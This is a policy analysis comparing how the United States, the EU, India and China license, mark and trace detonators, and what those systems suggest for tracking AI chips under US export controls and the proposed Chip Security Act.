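# Detonator Licensing and Serial Numbers as a Model for Tracking AI Chips

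## What detonators and AI chips are, and why governments control them

A detonator, or blasting cap, is a small device that sets off a larger explosive charge. Mines, quarries and construction firms use hundreds of millions of them a year. Many governments let only licensed people make, sell or use detonators, and some also require a number on each one and a record of who holds it. An AI chip is a high-end processor that data centres use to train or run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, and Congress is now considering whether to require that exporters be able to confirm where their chips are after the sale. Detonator controls are older but have a similar aim, which is to keep a small, lawful, widely sold component away from a few people without stopping everyone else from buying it. How well they serve as a model for chips depends on how each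 product works, who buys it, and what governments want the controls to achieve.

### Detonators

The bulk explosive in a commercial blast is deliberately hard to set off. More than 90% of the commercial explosives that American firms use are based on ammonium nitrate, according to the Institute of Makers of Explosives' *Commercial Explosives & Supply Chain*. The Institute, a trade body, gives safety as one reason, because the compound, which is also a fertiliser, is fairly inert on its own. Federal transport rules reserve the term "blasting agent" for material that has been tested and found "so insensitive that there is very little probability of accidental initiation", as quoted in Pennsylvania's *Blasting Terms*. Crews can truck such material to a quarry and load it into the rock with little risk that a knock or a spark will set it off. To explode, the charge needs a sharp shock, which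 the detonator supplies.

Coal mining has been the main use of explosives in the United States, ahead of construction, quarrying and other mining, according to the US Geological Survey's *Explosives Statistics and Information* page. The Institute of Makers of Explosives also lists oil and gas, renewable energy and demolition, and says there are users in all 50 states. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses this trade. The latest count in ATF's *Explosives in the United States* (2025) was 9,309 federal licensees and permittees, including fireworks firms.

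American buyers purchased 39.2 million detonators in 2018 and more in the years to 2022, according to IndexMundi. The country used slightly less than 3.2 billion pounds of explosives in 2022, or at most about 80 pounds per detonator. A heavy, otherwise stable load of explosives therefore depends on a pocket-sized detonator to set it off.

In the United States, the ATF licence covers explosive materials generally, including the bulk charge, but detonators are easier to restrict. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, and the Institute asks Congress to make sure that no new law hinders its supply. Detonators have almost no use outside blasting and come from specialised factories, so restricting them inconveniences few people besides blasters. However, because detonators are small, a storekeeper will notice a missing truckload of ammonium nitrate long before a missing handful of detonators.

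### AI chips

An AI chip does a very large number of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its chips GPUs, and Google calls its own TPUs. The companies whose names are on the chips mostly do not make them. For example, Google designs the overall architecture of its chips, and the chip company Broadcom turns that into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* and its accompanying notes. A finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to join the parts.

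The chip then goes into a server. Nvidia assembles some servers itself, but firms such as Dell and Supermicro build or sell most of them. One 2023 estimate cited by Epoch AI put Nvidia's own H100 servers at about 20% of the company's data-centre revenue. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips usually ship in racks of 72. Some servers go straight to the company that will run them, and others pass through distributors and resellers, so a chip may have had several owners before anyone switches it on. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon owned the most AI computing power at the end of 2025.

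Data centre owners often rent out their chips by the hour to customers who may be in another country, so one company can hold a chip while another uses it. By contrast, anyone using a detonator must physically have it.

| | Detonators | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 672 million in China alone (2024) | About 9 million worldwide (2025, last quarter partly counted) |
| Unit price | Probably under $9 on average | About $3,000 to $43,000 |
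| Makers | Top five hold just over 30% of the world market | Five designers account for the large majority of computing power |
| Typical buyer | Mining, quarrying and construction firms | Large cloud and AI companies |

These figures are not equally reliable. The chip total adds up Epoch AI's estimates for each chip model in each quarter of 2025, and it is probably too low. It is missing late-year sales for several designers, and Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped about 2.5 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, while Nvidia has disclosed 3 million. The total also combines very different products, from Amazon's Trainium2 at about $4,000 to Nvidia's B300 at about $43,000.

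The sources on detonators are weaker. The figure for China's output comes from a market-research prospectus, 观研报告网's *中国工业雷管行业发展趋势研究与未来投资分析报告（2025-2032年）* (2025), which reports that production has fallen since 2020. The makers' share comes from a MarketPublishers prospectus (2026) whose regional shares add up to more than 100%. Its forecast that the world market will reach $5.9 billion by 2032 gives a rough ceiling on the average price. Dividing that sum by China's 2024 output alone gives less than $9 per detonator. The real average should be lower, because today's market is smaller and other countries also make detonators.

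China alone makes roughly 70 detonators for every AI chip made worldwide, and even with wide margins of error, that makes the number of chips a poor objection to a registry. A registry could also be useful without covering older chips. Epoch estimates that total AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so if that pace held, a registry of only new chips would cover half of all capacity within a year.

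### American export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, issued its first broad restrictions on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It wanted to keep China from using them to modernise its military and extend surveillance. In a follow-up rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

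The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement from China to a longer list of countries. Applications for most of those countries carried a presumption of approval, unless the company receiving the chips had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever it took delivery. The rule also ended Nvidia's sales to China of the A800 and H800, which it had modified to stay within the 2022 limits. Nvidia sold its next model for China, the H20, from February 2024 until the US banned those sales in April 2025.

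The United States has since tightened its controls and then loosened them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that the seller ships to American users. Another requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers for unauthorised remote access.

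The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule but tightens other controls, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government sees a risk of diversion, unless the buyer is headquartered in America. They also need a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide significant computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This second requirement also applies to later transfers of the chips, even when the new holder had no part in the original sale.

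These controls all work through licensing. Officials learn of a later transfer if someone applies for permission or an investigator discovers it. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would also require chips' locations to be verified. In November, senators were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a set of chip restrictions to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Another of the measures would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

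### Two reasons to track chips

The Chip Security Act is meant to help enforce existing export rules by tracking chips. An export licence depends on who the buyer is and where the chips will go, but the chips can be resold or moved after delivery. If nobody can detect this, licensing burdens honest exporters without stopping smugglers.

The other reason is that governments want to know who could train very capable models, whether or not any chips have been smuggled. Epoch AI describes the quantity of AI chips as a key factor in the field's ability to train and deploy models. If that is right, a government with good records of large chip holdings would also have a rough list of the organisations able to train such models. The list would be rough because some organisations rent chips instead of owning them. Records of ownership would list Amazon's data centre under Amazon, even if another organisation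 was training a model there.

Enforcing export controls requires information only about chips that leave the country. Knowing who could train which AI models also requires information about domestic chips, including those held by the four largest owners, all American companies that need no export licence to fill a data centre at home. It is therefore consistent to support tracking exports but oppose a census of all chips.

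### Four tools and three aims

"Tracking" loosely describes several ways governments control goods. Detonator regulation uses four tools, and a government can adopt any of them without the rest.

Licensing determines who may have the goods. An American explosives licence or permit authorises a person or firm to carry on a trade over time, whereas a chip export licence authorises particular exports to a particular buyer. The export licence is therefore much weaker evidence of whether that buyer is fit to hold chips in general.

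Marking makes goods identifiable. An item-level number is unique to one unit, while a batch mark is shared by everything one plant made in a given shift or day. American rules require only a batch mark on a box of detonators.

A custody record lists who received the goods, when, and who received them next. It doesn't require numbering each item, since a quarry can log that it received forty detonators and used thirty-eight. If each detonator has its own number, the log can also show which forty the quarry received.

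Inspection means checking records against the physical stock. ATF inspects its licensees' records and their magazines, where they store explosives. For chips, the nearest equivalent is an end-use check, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that the goods are where the exporter said. Location verification does part of this check remotely.

The Chip Security Act shows how easily these are confused. Its drafters would accept facility inspections, company attestations, which are only the holder's word, or ping-based location verification, which times signals between a chip and trusted servers to calculate how far away the chip could be. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House committee's version, which describes the inspection option as "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department would choose among the options, so two people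 who support the bill may have quite different systems in mind.

Governments also want the tools for different purposes: to deter diversion, to detect it, or to trace an item afterwards. An inspector who counts 990 detonators in a store whose log lists 1,000 has detected a loss without needing serial numbers. That count would not help police trace a detonator found in the boot of a car. They would need a mark on the detonator and a custody record that connects the mark to a buyer. If the detonator has only a batch mark, the trace may end in a list of every customer who bought from that day's production. Conversely, if a country numbered every detonator but never inspected stores, a theft could go unnoticed until a stolen detonator turned up.

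Tracing a chip likewise requires someone to recover it, or at least to read its number. Customs officers can do that when they open a crate in Singapore, but not when the chip is in a server already running in a Chinese data centre. Proposals for chips therefore emphasise detection more than detonator law does.

Deterrence depends on what a would-be diverter expects to happen. A licensed firm may follow the rules because an inspector could visit and it could lose its licence, while a thief without a licence mainly fears being traced. Deterrence is the hardest of the three aims to measure, because nobody records the thefts that people decided not to commit.

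## How the United States licenses detonators without numbering each one

Unlike a new gun, a detonator sold in America does not need a serial number. The federal marking rule, 27 CFR 555.109, generally requires makers and importers to mark each cartridge or bag of explosives as well as the outer packaging. For detonators, they need only mark the containers, according to *Identification of explosive materials* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

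The mark gives the manufacturer's name and the place, date and shift of manufacture. A plant that runs only one shift a day can leave out the shift. On imported detonators, the importer's name and address replace the manufacturer's name. An amendment in the Federal Register (2005) extended the marking rule to importers, and the exception for detonators also applies to importers.

The rule does not require numbers on the cases either, so two cases packed an hour apart may be indistinguishable in the records. European Union law, by contrast, requires a unique code on each detonator. In a 2003 notice on govinfo, ATF described the marks as a way to trace explosives through licensees' records, but declined to require more detailed marks on each fireworks shell. Because the marks do not identify individual detonators, the American system depends mainly on restricting who may hold them and counting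 how many each holder has.

### Who may buy

Much of the present licensing system comes from the Safe Explosives Act, which became law in November 2002 as part of the Homeland Security Act. Since 24 May 2003, anyone who receives explosives has needed a federal licence or permit, according to ATF's *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (2003). Manufacturers, importers and dealers need a licence, while firms that only use explosives, such as quarries and construction firms, need a permit.

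Applicants must send ATF the fingerprints and photographs of their "responsible persons", the people who direct the firm's dealings in explosives. They must also give names and identifying details for employees who will be allowed to possess explosives. The Act extended the time ATF has to decide on an application from 45 days to 90.

The law bars several groups from possessing explosives, and the Act added more. The barred groups include fugitives, unlawful drug users, people under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and most foreigners who are not permanent residents. A dealer may not supply explosives to anyone it knows or has reason to believe is in one of these groups, anyone it knows is under 21, or anyone it has reasonable cause to believe will use them unlawfully.

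### From order to delivery

eCFR's *Conduct of Business or Operations* sets out the steps of a sale as they stood in August 2026. A rule in force since 26 October may have relaxed some of the delivery checks.

When a quarry with a user permit orders from a dealer for the first time, it sends the dealer a certified copy of its permit, which it can make itself by photocopying the permit and signing a statement that the copy is true. It also sends its taxpayer number, its business addresses, a list of the people who may accept delivery, and a certified statement of what the explosives are for, such as quarrying or road building. The quarry has to keep the list current, but it revises the statement of use only when the details change, so one statement can cover years of orders.

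The dealer must verify the permit before it releases anything. It may keep supplying the quarry for up to 45 days after the permit expires, unless it has reason to believe that the quarry has lost its authority to operate. If a quarry employee collects the detonators or receives them from the dealer's own truck, the dealer checks the employee's identity document and confirms that the name is on the list. If a hired carrier delivers them, the dealer instead checks the driver's licence and records the names of the driver and the carrier. In that case, the rule does not expressly require anyone to check identities at the quarry gate.

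ATF takes no part in this sale. Once the quarry has a user permit, it can buy as many detonators as it can lawfully store, as often as it likes. This burdens each transaction less than chip export licensing does, but it relies on ATF having judged the buyer well when it issued the permit, and on the buyer not having changed since.

Small buyers can use a limited permit, which allows only six deliveries a year, all from sellers in the holder's home state. ATF issues the holder six coupons, and the holder attaches one to a transaction form for each purchase. Each delivery must match a single form and a single invoice and arrive in one shipment, so a buyer cannot use one coupon for several truckloads. A user-limited permit is good for only one purchase. The dealer signs and dates the front of the permit and adds its licence number, so the buyer cannot use it again.

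After a sale to a limited permit holder, the seller keeps one copy of the form and mails the other to ATF. ATF therefore learns of every purchase by someone who buys explosives a few times a year, but gets no such form when a large quarry buys a thousand detonators. A government that wanted to know who could train the most capable AI models would instead need reports on the largest buyers, because it would care most about the largest holdings.

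### Storage and stock records

Firms keep detonators in magazines, generally apart from other explosives. Under 27 CFR 555.204, they have to check each magazine at least every seven days for signs of a break-in or missing stock, but they do not have to do a full count.

Under eCFR's *Records and Reports*, a dealer that receives or sells detonators must record the date, the manufacturer, the identification marks, the quantity, a description and the other party's licence or permit number. It must usually do so by the close of the next business day, but if it has a complete invoice, it can take up to seven days to copy the details into its permanent records. A quarry makes a similar entry for all the detonators it buys. Firms keep these records on their premises for five years.

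Each firm also keeps a daily summary for every magazine, listing by manufacturer or brand how many detonators went in, how many came out and how many remain. The rule does not require a count to get the last figure, so a clerk could work it out by subtraction. ATF's *Daily Summary of Magazine Transactions* (2011), a guide for licensees, says that a firm must take at least one physical count each calendar year. Firms must also count their stock when they open, close or move to another region, or whenever ATF demands it in writing.

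A firm must report a theft or loss to ATF within 24 hours of discovering it, and ATF's tallies of those reports are some of the main evidence on how well the system works. A firm can comply fully and still report a theft months after it happened, if that is when it discovers the theft. If a thief takes five detonators from a box of a hundred and closes the lid, the weekly check may well miss it and the daily summary will still show a hundred. The firm might not discover the shortage until the annual count.

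Inspectors also visit every licensee and permittee regularly, according to ATF's *Explosives* page. It is illegal for a firm to knowingly falsify or omit an entry in its records.

The more than 9,000 firms keep nearly all of these records themselves. ATF has no live national ledger of detonators, so it must ask the firms when it wants to follow a shipment. When a firm closes and nobody takes over the business, it has 30 days to hand its records to ATF, which has a centre for them in Martinsburg, West Virginia. About 250 firms a year do so, and ATF estimates that each transfer takes half an hour, according to PolicyRisk's *ATF Seeks Input on Explosives Licensees' Shutdown Record Rules* (2026). Without this rule, one dealer's bankruptcy could leave ATF unable to trace detonators from a factory to hundreds of customers.

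### One case of detonators

Suppose a factory packs a case of 100 detonators during the day shift on 2 March 2026. A dealer buys the case on 9 March and sells it to a quarry on 16 March. Two days later, the quarry's blaster takes 40 detonators out of the magazine and returns two. The quarry has no other detonators of that brand.

| Record | What it shows | Includes the batch mark? |
|---|---|---|
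| Factory's production log | How many detonators of this type the shift made on 2 March | Yes |
| Factory's sales log | 100 sold on 9 March, and the dealer's licence number | Yes |
| Dealer's purchase log | 100 received on 9 March, and the factory's name, address and licence number | Yes |
| Dealer's sales log | 100 sold on 16 March, and the quarry's permit number | Yes |
| Quarry's purchase log | 100 received on 16 March, and the dealer's name, address and licence number | Yes |
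| Quarry's magazine summary | 40 out and 2 in on 18 March, leaving 62 | Not required |

The batch mark can disappear from the records once the detonators are in the quarry's magazine. If the quarry already had 300 of the same brand there from an earlier batch, the summary would show 362 left, but not which batch the blaster had used.

These rules also don't require the quarry to record that the missing 38 exploded. A manufacturer or dealer that uses its own explosives generally has to log their use, but a permit holder logs only its purchases, any surplus it passes on and the daily totals for each magazine. If the blaster fired 35 detonators and stole three, the magazine summary would still balance. Only a separate record of the blast, which state law or the company might require, could reveal the discrepancy.

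If police later find one of those three detonators in a shed, an expert might recognise the manufacturer from the design. Some makers also choose to print a code on the detonator. Without a code, federal records will not connect the detonator to a particular shift, dealer or quarry.

If the police also found the box, ATF could ask the factory which dealers had bought detonators from that shift, then ask those dealers who their customers were. If the shift had filled 200 cases, which went to eight dealers and then to 60 customers, the trace would end with 60 names. Investigators could compare those names with theft reports, but this quarry never reported a theft because its records never showed a shortage. If the detonator had been in the shed for more than five years, the companies could lawfully have thrown their records away.

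A serial number logged at each sale would have led the police to the quarry, but it would have identified the blaster only if the quarry had also recorded who signed out which detonators.

Stock counts should work better for AI chips than for detonators. Blasters use up detonators every working day, so a falling count is normal and can hide theft. Chips stay in the data centre after use, so a company that had 10,000 last month and has 9,900 now should be able to show that it sold, returned or scrapped the other hundred. An inspector could find such a shortage with a simple count, although serial numbers would help show that nobody had swapped in cheaper chips or borrowed some for the day.

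### The case for less paperwork

The explosives industry's complaints to ATF have focused on deliveries. The first rules under the Safe Explosives Act required an Explosives Delivery Record whenever a hired carrier collected explosives from a licensee. The government dropped the form in September 2003. The Department of Justice (2003) said that ATF considered the form unduly burdensome and unnecessary, and that ATF did not expect its removal to lead to diversion. That seems reasonable, since the form mostly repeated information the seller already had, and the seller still had to check the driver's licence and write down the names of the driver and carrier.

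Companies also objected to a rule for deliveries to limited permit holders. When the seller hires the carrier, the driver has to check the identity of whoever accepts the explosives and send the details to the seller. According to an ATF ruling, the industry considered this an undue burden on carriers. Drivers worried that the check would take too long, and that they could be personally liable if they handed explosives to the wrong person. These complaints are fair, but the check is not redundant, because the driver may be the only person on the seller's side who sees who takes the detonators.

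ATF's estimates suggest that individual forms cost little to complete. For example, anyone who stores explosives has to notify the local fire authority, so that firefighters know what they may be facing. ATF's *Notification to Fire Safety Authority of Storage of Explosive Materials* (2024) estimates that 10,000 respondents spend 5,000 hours a year on these notices, at a cost of $223,950 in staff time, or about $22 per respondent. The daily logs and stock counts probably cost firms far more. The regulations ease this burden somewhat by letting firms use commercial invoices as permanent records and ask ATF to approve a different record-keeping system if it would show the same information.

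ATF has recently become more sympathetic to such complaints. In 2025 it committed to rebuilding trust with firearms and explosives licensees, and in April 2026 it announced 34 final and proposed rule changes (ATF, 2026). Its director said enforcement would focus on wilful violators, not inadvertent errors. Another rule, in force since June, ended a requirement for importers of plastic explosives to file an attestation in triplicate.

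In September 2026 ATF issued four more explosives rules, two final and two proposed. One of the final rules completes the Safe Explosives Act regulations, which had been interim since 2003. Published summaries of it differ. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that it makes the background-check, licensing and delivery-verification requirements permanent. PolicyRisk's *ATF's Explosives-Storage 'Magazine Questionnaire' Is Less Glossy Than It Sounds* reports that licence holders must now tell ATF about changes in key personnel, but no longer have to verify who accepts deliveries for them. Both could be right if ATF dropped the drivers' identity check and kept the checks that sellers make themselves.

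The other final rule adds paperwork. Firms must now notify the fire authority every year, and again when they stop storing explosives.

The two proposals concern storage, and the comment period for both closed on 24 November. One would abolish a category of magazine, which ATF expects to save the industry about $4.9 million over ten years, Bureaucracy Times reports. That is roughly $50 a year for each federal licensee and permittee.

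## How Europe, India and China number and trace each detonator

EU law requires a unique code on nearly every detonator, and each firm that handles the detonator must record the code. If the detonator in the shed had come from an EU quarry, police would probably not have needed the box. China also gives every electronic detonator a code, and blasting crews need authorisation before they fire it. India runs a central tracking system, but its barcodes for detonators go on packages. To identify a single detonator, the Indian regulator relies on a number stored in the chip of electronic detonators.

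That chip controls the delay before the detonator fires and communicates with the blasting controller, the device a crew uses to set off a blast. Electric detonators have wires but no chip, non-electric ones receive their signal through a thin tube, and plain detonators have neither wires nor a tube.

| | Smallest unit with its own code | Where the main records are | Does the tracking system authorise each blast? |
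|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | With each firm | No |
| European Union | Each detonator, or a sealed packet of very small ones | With each firm | No |
| India | Inner package, or each detonator if electronic | On the regulator's server | No, but the controller needs a password |
| China | Each electronic detonator | On an online platform, with police monitoring | Yes |

### The European code

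The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2008/43/EC* (2008), which followed the 2004 Madrid train bombings, requires manufacturers and importers to mark civil explosives with a unique code. *Identification and Traceability of Explosives*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives SAMPLE AT 123 001002X as an example of the format.

SAMPLE stands for the manufacturer's name. AT is Austria, the country where the explosive was made or entered the EU market. The national authority assigns the number 123, which identifies the factory. The manufacturer designs the last part, 001002X, which covers the product and what the directive calls "logistical information". Anyone who finds the detonator can identify the factory from the code, but only the manufacturer can interpret the last part. A barcode or matrix code beside the text lets a scanner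 read the same information.

If the factory is outside the EU, an authority in the importing country assigns its number. AT 123 could therefore be the number of a factory on another continent whose detonators enter the EU through Austria.

Manufacturers print or stamp the code on the metal shell of a plain detonator, or attach it there on a sticky label. On other kinds, they may put a label on the wires or tube instead. Each case also needs a label that corresponds to the codes inside it, so a storekeeper who has the maker's list of contents could log a full case with one scan. Manufacturers may add an electronic tag to each detonator and each case, and they may supply peel-off copies of the labels for customers. The copies must be recognisable as copies, to prevent misuse. A distributor that repacks detonators must make sure the code is on both the detonators and their new packet.

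An item too small for the manufacturer's part of the code needs only the country letters, the factory number and the barcode. If even those do not fit, or the item's shape makes marking impossible, the manufacturer must put the full code on the smallest packet and seal the packet. A plain detonator in such a packet still needs the country letters and factory number, and the packet must show how many detonators it contains.

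For these smallest detonators, Europe's system is closer to America's. Police can trace a loose one only to the factory that made it. However, each packet has its own code, whereas an American box has the same mark as everything made in the same shift.

### Who has to keep the records

The directive requires each firm to record the code and type of every explosive it handles, and the company or person that receives it. The firm must also record each detonator's location until it uses the detonator or passes it on. These records are meant to identify the holder of any explosive at any time.

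Firms must protect their records from accidental or malicious damage and test them regularly, although the directive sets no interval. They must keep the data for ten years after delivery or, if they know when the explosive's life ended, for ten years after that. American firms have to keep theirs for only five years. European firms must also give the authorities the name and contact details of someone who can answer questions about an explosive outside business hours.

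That contact matters because the directive does not create a central database. Suppose the detonator in the shed reads SAMPLE AT 123 001002X. Police ask the factory, which names a dealer, and the dealer names a quarry. After two enquiries they have the name of one customer, compared with 60 in the American example. But if the dealer cannot answer until Monday, police cannot identify the quarry before then.

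The quarry's records should also be more useful than in America. British rules require the quarry to record whether and when it used each explosive. If a blaster fires 35 detonators, steals three and reports all 38 as used, the log will include the codes of the stolen three. Item-level numbers do not help anyone detect the theft sooner, but police who find one of the stolen detonators can prove that the entry is false.

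Member states can add their own central system. Italian law provides for one, but the Dipartimento della Pubblica Sicurezza, the national public security department, told firms in a circular to use their own systems until the state adopted the central one. Until then, firms had to be able to supply the data to any authority that asked.

In Britain, HSE keeps a central list of factory codes, but firms keep the records of who holds which explosives. When inspectors find marked explosives, they copy the markings from up to three items and check any British factory codes against HSE's list. They refer foreign codes to colleagues, who check them with the country concerned. The guidance tells inspectors not to open boxes for this purpose, so they check only items that are already accessible. A British firm that stops trading must hand its records to the enforcing authority, which keeps them for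 the rest of the ten-year retention period.

Europe's example shows that a government can number every item without holding the list of owners itself. A chip registry could work the same way, with sellers keeping the records and officials asking for them when they find a smuggled chip. The directive applies to every firm in the chain within the EU, but a chip registry would be weaker where chips pass through resellers abroad, because American officials would have less power to make them answer.

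### Delays, exemptions and costs

European firms were originally due to start marking and record-keeping in April 2012. *Commission Directive 2012/4/EU* (2012) postponed marking by one year, to 5 April 2013, and record-keeping by three years, to 5 April 2015. The European Commission explained that the computer systems had taken longer to develop than it had expected. It also thought it impractical to make companies keep two kinds of record while older stock without codes was still in the supply chain.

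Associations of manufacturers and users had asked for the delay. According to the trade magazine Aggregates Business, they needed time to develop and test a software and scanning system that all manufacturers could share, and to train the people who would use it. A task force that included the Commission, manufacturers, users and software firms wrote guidance for the whole supply chain and leaflets in nine languages for users.

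Putting the codes on the explosives thus took one extra year, and getting everyone to record them took three extra years, which suggests that numbering was the easier part. A quarry that had previously only counted its detonators now had to keep track of each one by its code. If chips followed the same pattern, the slow part of a registry would be record-keeping by distributors and resellers, and Congress would be wise to give them a later deadline than manufacturers.

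The directive leaves out explosives that a pump truck delivers straight into the blast hole and explosives that crews make on site and load immediately. Neither has a package to label. The main charge in such a blast has no code, so tracing depends on the detonators and on the boosters, the small charges that help set off the main one. The 2012 amendment also exempted fuses and the small primers used in ammunition, because the Commission thought their misuse would do much less harm. The Commission promised to review by the end of 2020 whether better technology would allow full codes on the smallest items.

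There is less evidence on the cost of compliance. When HSE (2010) consulted police, manufacturers, importers and users on the British rules, almost 55% of respondents thought its cost estimate was too low, and HSE revised it. Respondents who expected to pay had an incentive to say this, but they also knew more than HSE about how their own storerooms worked.

HSE's *The Identification and Traceability of Explosives (Amendment) Regulations 2012* (2012) later put the total net gain to British business from the delay and the new exemptions at about £70,000. This is the saving from relaxing the rules in 2012, not the cost of numbering every detonator. It is surprisingly small for a delay that the industry had campaigned for across Europe. Perhaps firms mainly needed time to get the software working, or perhaps HSE had underestimated the costs again.

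### How Great Britain treats EU codes now

Great Britain has kept item-level codes since leaving the EU. Importers whose explosives have no code can apply to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for a British one. Explosives that already have a code from an EU member state do not need another, according to HSE's *Identification and traceability of explosives*, last updated in May 2026. The importer only has to tell HSE about the existing code when applying for approval to import them.

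Britain accepts EU codes whether or not the EU accepts British ones. It also accepts Northern Ireland's codes, which the Northern Ireland Office issues. A country with a chip registry could likewise accept the manufacturer's existing serial number, or one from an ally's registry, without first negotiating a common format.

### India's central tracking system

In February 2018 India's Petroleum and Explosives Safety Organisation (PESO), part of the commerce ministry, announced a System for Explosives Tracking and Tracing (SETT). Lexplosion, an Indian compliance firm, says SETT was meant to follow every explosive from manufacturer to user and to connect the tracking to PESO's existing systems for licences and returns. The first phase started on 1 January 2019 and covered whole boxes, which the government said it would track in real time, according to a Press Trust of India report published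 by ChiniMandi, *PESO Issues 14 Licences To Distilleries For Storage, Supply Of Ethanol*.

PESO planned to extend barcodes to the packages inside each box in March 2020, but the pandemic delayed this until 1 April 2021. According to Lexplosion's *PESO advises stakeholders to start onboarding for Level II and Level III* (2021), several classes of explosive needed Level III barcodes, which go on individual units, but Class 6 Division 3 needed only Level II barcodes. A notification from the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (2023) includes electric detonators in that category.

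PESO kept the distinction when it tightened the rules in August 2023. It advised manufacturers to stop making products not yet set up for unit-level barcodes, but exempted detonators, according to Aparajitha's *Circular regarding the Implementation SETT Level III* (2023). A cartridge of explosive in India may therefore have its own barcode, while a detonator shares one with the rest of its packet.

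Manufacturers enter each day's production online. PESO's *Help-Operational Guidelines for LE-1 (Form-20 / SME / ANFO licence)* tells them to upload a file of barcodes and select the magazine that will receive the goods. The software checks the file and displays its contents for the manufacturer to confirm. The manufacturer can then delete a mistaken entry and start again, but it can't change anything after it submits its return at the end of the month.

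The licence holder scans the explosives when they leave a magazine for a blast. PESO's *Help-Operational Guidelines for Online RE-13* describes how to create the electronic pass for this. The licence holder can upload a file of barcodes, pick boxes from a list that starts with the oldest stock, or send a draft pass to an employee's registered phone. The employee then scans the boxes with PESO's mobile app and uploads the barcodes to the server. The licence holder can also enter a quantity without barcodes.

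When the licence holder picks boxes from the list, the software saves the entry only if their contents match the quantity on the pass. Detonators need a separate pass linked to the one for the main explosives, and the licence holder cannot print the main pass until the detonator pass exists. If some explosives come back, the licence holder enters the returned quantity and the matching barcodes.

The American quarry in the earlier example kept its own magazine summary, which ATF would see only if it asked or visited. In India, the equivalent entry goes onto PESO's server. But on the login page of its *System for Explosives Tracking & Tracing (SETT)*, PESO disclaims responsibility for losses due to inaccurate information and asks users to check their own accounts. A central database saves officials from calling each firm, but its accuracy still depends on what the firms enter.

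India is moving to detonators that can be identified electronically. In September 2023 the government decided to phase out production of electric detonators by the end of the 2024–25 financial year, citing security and public safety. PESO's letter to manufacturers, *Phasing out Instantaneous Electric Detonatros* (2025), gave 30 June 2025 as the final date and encouraged them to offer electronic or non-electric shock-tube detonators instead.

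PESO observed in the letter that electronic detonators already seemed to have a unique ID in their chips, and told manufacturers to ensure that they did. It also required controllers to have a password for the actual user to enter. The chip ID gives each electronic detonator an item-level number, which SETT's barcodes do not. However, the letter contains no instruction for manufacturers to upload those numbers to SETT, and shock-tube detonators do not need a chip.

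### China's authorisation before firing

China requires a permit at every stage of handling civil explosives. Henan province's *河南省民用爆炸物品安全管理办法* (河南省人民政府, 2023) bans making, selling, buying or transporting them, or carrying out blasting, without a permit. It also bans lending explosives, pledging them as security or giving them away. The industry regulator supervises production and sales, while the police supervise purchases, transport and blasting, and monitor where explosives go.

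China began coding detonators before they contained chips. A standards plan from Shaanxi province's industry department, 陕西省工业和信息化厅, lists a 2003 coding standard for industrial detonators. A second standard, GA 1531, covers information management for electronic detonators and took effect on 1 February 2019, according to Code of China's *General rules for information management of industrial electronic detonators*.

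*工业电子雷管使用指南* (2026), a guide from the explosives industry's association (中国爆破器材行业协会) that took effect in March 2026, gives the fullest description of how crews should apply GA 1531. It sets out what firms should do, but some crews may not follow it. Each electronic detonator has unique identifying information, including a code on its shell and a barcode or matrix code.

Before a blast, the firm needs a blasting permit from the police. It then registers the controller it will use, the project or contract, and the blasting area on an online platform for civil explosives. The area can have a radius of up to 5 km and must match what the government approved for the project. The firm can register several areas for a project that covers more ground. It also enters its own details and those of its blasting staff in the controller.

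Next, the crew downloads an authorisation for the detonators on site, or gets one in advance if there is no signal there. The controller is supposed to check the authorisation, including where blasting is allowed or forbidden and the detonators' firing passwords, and to check again shortly before firing. If either check fails, the blast should not go ahead. Afterwards, the crew uploads a record of the blast.

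The authorisation also expires. A crew that misses the date has to return the detonators to the store, have them reissued and download a new authorisation. Underground stores may not keep detonators past the authorised period either.

American and European records show what a firm did with its detonators. The Chinese system is also meant to prevent unauthorised blasts, by restricting each detonator to a set place, period and registered controller. This is the closest working equivalent to remote permission for AI chips. However, a detonator fires only once, whereas a chip runs for years, so its permission would have to be renewed many times.

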